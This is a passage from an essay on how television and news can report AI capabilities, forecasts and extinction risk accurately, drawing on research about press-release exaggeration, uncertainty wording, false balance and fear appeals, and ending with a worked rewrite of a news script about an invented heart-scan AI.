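Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger seems theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. The same poll gives him some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI.

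Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast something that keeps doubling will grow, and find it hard to relate to an event unlike anything they have experienced. Research on other subjects supports each explanation, but the test of 18 messages does not show which of them applies to AI.

Many answers may also be shallow. Someone who had never thought about extinction before a pollster raised it can say "likely" without changing any plans. The small difference between 7% and 6% fits this explanation well, because a firm belief that humanity was about to die out ought to outweigh other issues.

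People can reasonably give a large danger low priority. A voter who expects extinction only in the distant future, or thinks no politician could prevent it, may put the cost of food first. Researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe but name misinformation as their greatest worry are doing something similar.

Priorities can also change much faster than beliefs. Jain compares AI with abortion, where it was hard to tell from polls how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. His June figures came before the break-ins and Coxon. To test whether the September coverage changed voters' priorities, it would be better to ask again about their top two issues than to run another poll on whether people are concerned.

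### The Day After

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wanted an equivalent of *The Day After* for AI, and researchers have studied that film's effects. The film, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths that follow. About 100 million Americans watched it, roughly ten times the audience for *60 Minutes* in October 2026.

William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found surprisingly little change in their opinions. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also questioned people before and after, found that the film affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak reported stronger effects in 1989, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the film made the issue more important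 to people and mobilised them.

The film may have had its greatest effect through one viewer, Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and historians can't be sure what he would have done without the film.

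These studies show that a terrifying film can reach an enormous audience without changing opinions about policy. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI programme would also leave opinions unchanged. The film told Americans in 1983 little they didn't already know about nuclear weapons, whereas many viewers of an AI special are new to the subject, like the people whose views changed most at Harvard. On the other hand, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Viewers have no comparable memory to help them imagine a catastrophe caused by AI.

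The researchers also had no real control group. People who missed the film still heard about it for weeks, and many who saw it stayed for ABC's discussion with Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others. A survey taken afterwards therefore can't separate the film's effect from the effects of the discussion and the publicity.

### What Winfrey's endorsement did for Obama

The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Winfrey's 2007 endorsement of Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination brought him about a million votes, with a plausible range from roughly 420,000 to 1.6 million. They used sales of her magazine and of books she had recommended to estimate how popular she was in each county. Obama did better in the 2008 primaries where she was more popular, even after they allowed for other differences between counties.

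The estimate is reliable only if it allows for everything else that might make her readers favour Obama. If it does, it is better evidence of influence than most polls, because it measures votes rather than what people say about themselves.

Endorsing a candidate is still very different from presenting a special about AI. Obama and Hillary Clinton had similar policies, so a Democrat could follow Winfrey's advice just by voting, without giving up any important belief. In 2024 Winfrey told viewers to be alert but gave them no such simple choice. Many of her guests disagreed with one another, and her daily talk show had ended 13 years earlier.

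To measure the AI special in the same way, researchers would need a result they could count, and they could start with whether people follow its advice about cloned voices. They could invite a random half of a large group to watch the programme, phone everyone a month later with an imitation of a relative's voice (with their prior consent to this kind of test), and record how many hung up and called back.

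## Ways of informing an audience accurately

Researchers have hardly tested how to present AI accurately on television, so most of the useful evidence comes from studies of news about health, climate and the economy. Broadcasters can apply that evidence where claims about AI have the same flaws as claims about those subjects.

### Exaggeration at the source

University press offices do much of the exaggerating that people blame on journalists. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The researchers compared the releases with the scientific papers they described and with the 668 print and online news stories that followed. They looked for advice that went further than the paper's, correlations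 presented as causes, and results from animals or cells presented as results about people.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | News with it, after an exaggerated release | News with it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This is a correlation, and by the researchers' own standard it can't establish a cause. The obvious explanation is that reporters copy what they receive. Another possibility is that some topics tempt both press officers and reporters.

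Five years later the same group ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health press releases before issuing them, and the researchers randomly chose which edits to suggest for each. For some releases they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" where a study had found only a correlation. For others they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could establish a cause, or both kinds of edit. A control group got a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories, this time including broadcasts.

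Suggesting better wording for press releases made little difference to the accuracy of news coverage. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested wording and 52% when they hadn't. The gap for main claims was even smaller and could have been chance. One reason for the small effect is that press offices rejected more than half of the suggested headlines. Another is that most drafts were already careful, so the releases in the two groups ended up similar.

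Adams and colleagues also sorted the releases by what they contained when they went out. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, against 32% when it didn't. A warning about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release included one and in under 1% when it didn't. This comparison wasn't randomized, so careful press officers may have had better stories to begin with. Still, the reporters probably got those warnings from the releases.

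Attention from researchers may help make press releases more accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported such an improvement, though other pressures on press offices could have contributed.

AI companies have more to gain from an exciting announcement than universities do, and they often announce a result before outsiders have a paper to check it against. Reporters can still ask for the test conditions and call one person who knows the subject before repeating the result. Such a call would have stopped the false story about the Erdős problems. But coverage can be wrong even when accurate sources are available. Google had published the correct figure for Bengali a year before CBS got it wrong, and accurate press releases still led to exaggerated news 10% to 18% of the time.

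### Words and numbers for uncertainty

Reporters often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make audiences trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In one version of the first experiment, everyone read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

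Both groups noticed the uncertainty, but across the four experiments the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. In about 65% of random pairs, a person who had seen only the number would trust it more than a person who had read the vague sentence. For the range, the figure would be about 54%. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly changed it.

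The word "estimated" had no such drawback, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. Reporters who rely on it protect themselves without making the uncertainty clear to their audience.

Some readers on the BBC site saw a report that unemployment had risen "to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Compared with readers of the ordinary version, they considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) then surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A small loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, because the number deserves less trust than it appeared to without the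 range.

Words for probability cause a different problem, because people interpret them as different numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "unlikely" for one below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers in Illinois to read 13 sentences from or based on an IPCC report and give the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant. Among those who saw no definitions, only 3% gave a range entirely above 90% for "very likely", and 9% gave one entirely below 33% for "unlikely". Among those who could click to see the definitions, the shares were 6% and 24%.

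That test is strict, because an answer of "85% to 100%" for "very likely" failed it. The results are hardly more encouraging on a more lenient count, as about half the volunteers gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the number appeared beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their answers moved closer to the intended meaning and to one another's. The European Food Safety Authority reached the same view of the research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, warning that words alone can cause serious misunderstanding.

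If viewers behave like these readers, many will assume a higher probability than an expert means when she calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely," and a lower one than she means when she calls it "almost certain." An interviewer can fix this by asking her for a number.

The trust experiments dealt with uncertainty about present facts, so they apply best to capability claims, such as a model's score on a test. They apply less well to forecasts and probabilities of extinction. When AI researchers give answers from 1% to 20%, the range shows how far they disagree rather than a margin of error, and the true figure may lie outside it. A presenter therefore has to say whose numbers they are and that they are judgements. People in these studies could also reread a range, which viewers can't do with a spoken one, so it helps to put the figures on screen as well.

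### When two guests mislead

Producers who want to be fair often book one guest from each side. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested the effect of presenting both sides of a question that scientists have settled. They gave 327 people one of four kinds of news article: claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think experts were divided, which seems to explain why they were less certain.

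Those readers had no other information, so a sentence about what most experts think might have corrected the impression. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people the full breakdown of expert opinion, using a real panel of economists' answers on four subjects. On a carbon tax, 93% agreed with a statement in its favour and 2% disagreed. On the minimum wage, 38% agreed that raising it would make jobs noticeably harder to find, 36% disagreed, and the rest were uncertain. All 393 people in the analysis saw the percentages for one subject, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

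The pair of comments made people see less agreement on subjects where the economists largely agreed, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. People also became less willing to say that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On subjects where the economists were split, the comments made little difference.

Koehler had found a similar effect with film reviews. It was larger when people had to rate each comment (0.59 standard deviations) than when they didn't (0.29 and 0.35). This is a bad sign for television, where an argument between two people will hold viewers' attention better than a caption with percentages. A caption still seems worth having, because *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that showing readers where experts stand can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

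Some communicators lead with expert agreement. Most people can't check climate models or vaccine trials, so they rely on how many experts agree, and many guess too low. A consensus message corrects the guess, and their own belief tends to follow. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which a statement about the broad agreement among climate experts reduced the weight people gave to those who deny climate change. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people saw a consensus message and 43 did not. Those who saw it estimated agreement at 90% on average, compared with 84% for the others, and were less inclined to believe in a link between vaccines and autism.

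This method depends on having a large majority to report. No large majority of AI researchers agrees on the chance of an AI catastrophe, though a broadcaster could manufacture one by choosing a vague enough statement. Most would probably agree both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that it might never do so.

Even if most AI researchers agreed about superintelligence, their agreement would deserve less weight than climate scientists' agreement about the climate. Climate scientists agree because they have measured temperatures, gases and ice. Nobody has observed superintelligence, and experts' record on AI forecasts is mixed. Consensus messages suit narrower claims that people have checked, such as the claim that software can imitate a person's voice well enough to fool a relative.

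For catastrophic risk, it is better to show the full range of researchers' estimates. A graphic based on the 2023 AI Impacts survey could show 100 small human figures representing the researchers, coloured by how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was.

Koehler's results suggest that pairing two opponents does less harm on a question this divided than on vaccines. But he asked people how much the experts agreed, and didn't test whether they forgot the experts in between, the group that *The AI Doc* mostly left out. A producer with room for only two guests could choose both from nearer the middle, where they would have to argue about reasons.

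### Fear and remedies

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a threat. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined 248 samples from experiments between 1962 and 2014, with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who had seen one would score higher than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 58% of the time. The effect was larger when the message included efficacy information, which tells people what they can do about the threat and that doing it works.

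The extended parallel process model is a common theory of why this matters. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they believe in a remedy. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated two kinds of reassurance that earlier work had combined. The first is that a remedy works (a vaccine is the most effective protection against tetanus), and the second is that people can carry it out (choosing a secure password is easy). Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had a stronger effect when people were told that the remedy works. Telling people they could carry it out made no detectable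 difference.

Researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages can backfire. Albarracín told the University of Illinois, in *There is something to fear* (2015), that "there are no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". Critics such as Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. A 2013 analysis that Bigsby and Albarracín cite found no reliable effect on behaviour, but it included only eight comparisons.

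Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Saying you intend to get vaccinated takes less effort than going to a clinic. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured whether people got the vaccine, in that case against tetanus, and fear made no difference. The optimists therefore have the better evidence on attitudes and intentions, but neither camp has much on behaviour. Fear could also have a positive effect on average and still make some viewers switch off in disgust.

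Voice-cloning fraud suits this method well. A programme can explain in one sentence that hanging up and calling the relative's usual number works because the criminal doesn't control that number, and this kind of reassurance seems to help.

*The AI Doc* asks viewers to call their representatives. That is easy to do, but Bigsby and Albarracín found that ease isn't what makes such appeals effective. Viewers would need a reason to think that calls lead to laws and that the laws would prevent a catastrophe. This is hard to provide when the risk is extinction, because no presenter can promise that laws would prevent it. An honest appeal would name a measure that governments could take, explain what it is meant to prevent, and admit that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

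This research measures a message's success by whether people do what it recommends, so a false alarm could score as well as an accurate warning. A broadcaster has to use other evidence to judge how large the threat is before using these techniques.

### Advice written for AI reporters

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is the best-known list of mistakes in AI journalism. It is based on an analysis of more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and was published two months before ChatGPT came out. Much of it concerns ordinary reporting and has aged well, but some of the items about what AI can't do are now out of date.

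| Pitfall in the 2022 list | Does the advice still hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Describing AI as acting without human supervision | Needs changing. Agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, but reporters should still say who set the task and who was meant to be watching |
| Robot pictures with stories about software | Yes. Film villains beside a frightening sentence went with the lowest support for AI in the 2020 experiment |
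| Comparing AI with human skills | Partly. AI no longer works only in "a narrow range of settings", but a comparison still needs a named task and fair conditions |
| Comparing AI with electricity or the industrial revolution | Partly. Many experts now make this comparison, so a reporter can attribute it to them as a forecast |
| Claims about future progress without evidence | Yes, including claims that progress will stop |
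| Treating company staff as neutral, or repeating their publicity | Yes |
| Leaving out limitations, or burying them at the end | Yes, if the limitations are current |
| Presenting critics merely as "skeptics" | Yes. Viewers need to hear the critic's argument |
| Accuracy figures without the test conditions | Yes |
| Calling AI an inscrutable black box | Partly. Its makers can't fully explain it, but outsiders can test what it does |

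The item about future progress shows how hard these judgements are. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated it with a 2021 sentence from *The New York Times* predicting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational", and objected that such predictions are misleading without evidence. The prediction came true within weeks of their list's publication. They may still have been right about the article, since a forecast made without evidence can come true, but a reporter who had used the example to dismiss the idea of conversational chatbots would have misled readers badly.

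Their warning about the phrase "black box" needs the most care. They argued that it lets companies escape responsibility for their design choices. But Melanie Mitchell said in her conversation with Narayanan that even the engineers who made ChatGPT don't fully understand why it behaves as it does, so a reporter who says this is not wrong. The mistake is to leave out that a company can measure how often a model's answers are wrong even if it can't explain them.

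An AI tool's measured accuracy can depend on the conditions in which it was tested. Epic, a hospital software company, sold an algorithm to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*, the algorithm's accuracy score was originally 0.76 to 0.88. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, a study of nearly 30,000 hospital patients put it at 0.63. The original score would have sounded impressive on the news, but a reporter could have found the weakness by asking who tested the tool.

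*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the list, also raised the concern that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow present harms. Hoes and Gilardi later found no consistent sign of this in experiments with readers.

Language that makes AI sound human is hard to avoid. In an on-stage discussion with Mitchell, Narayanan said that he and his co-author had tried to keep all such language out of their book and had given up. "The model learned" is probably harmless, but "on its own" and "taught itself" are worth cutting because they imply that nobody chose the data or set the task.

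Other guides add questions about money and power. Garance Burke, who worked on the AI chapter of the Associated Press Stylebook, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask how well a system works, where it is used, who profits from it and which communities it may harm. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* describes a guide that advises reporters to question the data and look into a company's labour practices. This advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether reporters who follow it write more accurate stories.

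### Rewriting a script

Suppose a news anchor is about to read this introduction to a report on an invented AI system called Meridian:

> "A new AI called Meridian has taught itself to diagnose heart disease better than any doctor. Its makers say it will replace family doctors within a few years. And some experts warn that machines like this could wipe out humanity."

The 40-word script contains a capability claim, a forecast and a risk claim. It takes 16 seconds to read at 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for narration.

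**The capability claim.** The producer asks for the study behind the company's press release. It turns out that the system learned from scans on which doctors had marked the blocked arteries. The company tested it on patients of its own choosing, 400 of whom had a blocked artery, and it found 91% of them. Specialists looking at the same scans found 84%. Both raised about the same number of false alarms, which matters because a system that called every artery blocked would find 100%. The new version is:

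> "Meridian, a new AI that learned from doctors' notes on heart scans, found 91 percent of blocked arteries in its maker's own test. Specialists found 84 percent and raised as many false alarms."

This adds 16 words, or 6.4 seconds. The uncertainty from testing only 400 such patients is:

0.91 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.91 ± 0.03

Showing the range, 88% to 94%, on screen beside the 91% takes no extra time. The range doesn't account for how the company chose its patients, so the spoken version still has to include "its maker's own test".

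**The forecast.** "Replace family doctors" has no clear outcome, and "a few years" has no date. The producer calls the chief executive and asks what she expects to happen, by when, and how sure she is. She gives a much more modest answer:

> "Its chief executive, who would profit, sees a 70 percent chance that most American hospitals will use it by the end of 2030."

This adds 11 words, or 4.4 seconds, and anyone can check it in January 2031.

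**The risk claim.** "Machines like this" is the worst phrase in the script, because the experts who fear extinction are not talking about a program that reads heart scans. "Some experts" also hides how many there are. The producer replaces the sentence with the spread of answers from the 2023 survey:

> "A separate worry is future AI that outdoes people at everything. In a 2023 survey, about four in ten AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About four in ten saw less than a 5 percent chance, and the rest fell in between."

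That costs 43 words, or 17.2 seconds.

**The remedy.** Viewers have now heard about a threat and nothing about a response, so the producer adds one that doesn't promise too much:

> "Governments could require safety tests before release, but nobody knows whether tests would be enough."

These 15 words take 6 seconds. The whole script now has 125 words and lasts 50 seconds, 34 seconds longer than the original.

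### Whether accuracy loses viewers

Producers may object that viewers will change the channel if a programme includes many percentages. The nearest evidence is about whether newsrooms pick up a story. Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases got news coverage slightly more often than accurate ones. The difference was about seven percentage points for each kind of exaggeration (for advice, 59% against 52%), and each could be due to chance. In the randomised trial, newsrooms covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. They covered 53% of releases when the researchers had suggested a sentence about cause and effect and 56% when they had not, a difference that could also be due to chance.

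The trial was a weak test because the two groups of releases were so similar. It is stronger evidence against a large loss for careful press officers than against a small one. It also tested editors rather than viewers. Adams and colleagues cite a parallel study in which caveats made scientists seem less confident without lowering readers' interest, but that study didn't test viewers either. Nobody seems to have measured whether television viewers stop watching when a presenter gives a range or a second opinion. A streaming service could find out in a week by showing each viewer one of the two Meridian scripts at random and counting how many stop watching.

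Until someone does, the producer's fear is a reasonable guess. The objection about time is stronger, because 34 seconds is a lot in a newscast. Half of the extra time is spent on the survey, which has nothing to do with heart scans. If the producer cuts the risk claim and its remedy, the script drops to 55 words and 22 seconds, six seconds longer than the original. A separate report can then cover extinction, with time for someone to explain how it would happen.
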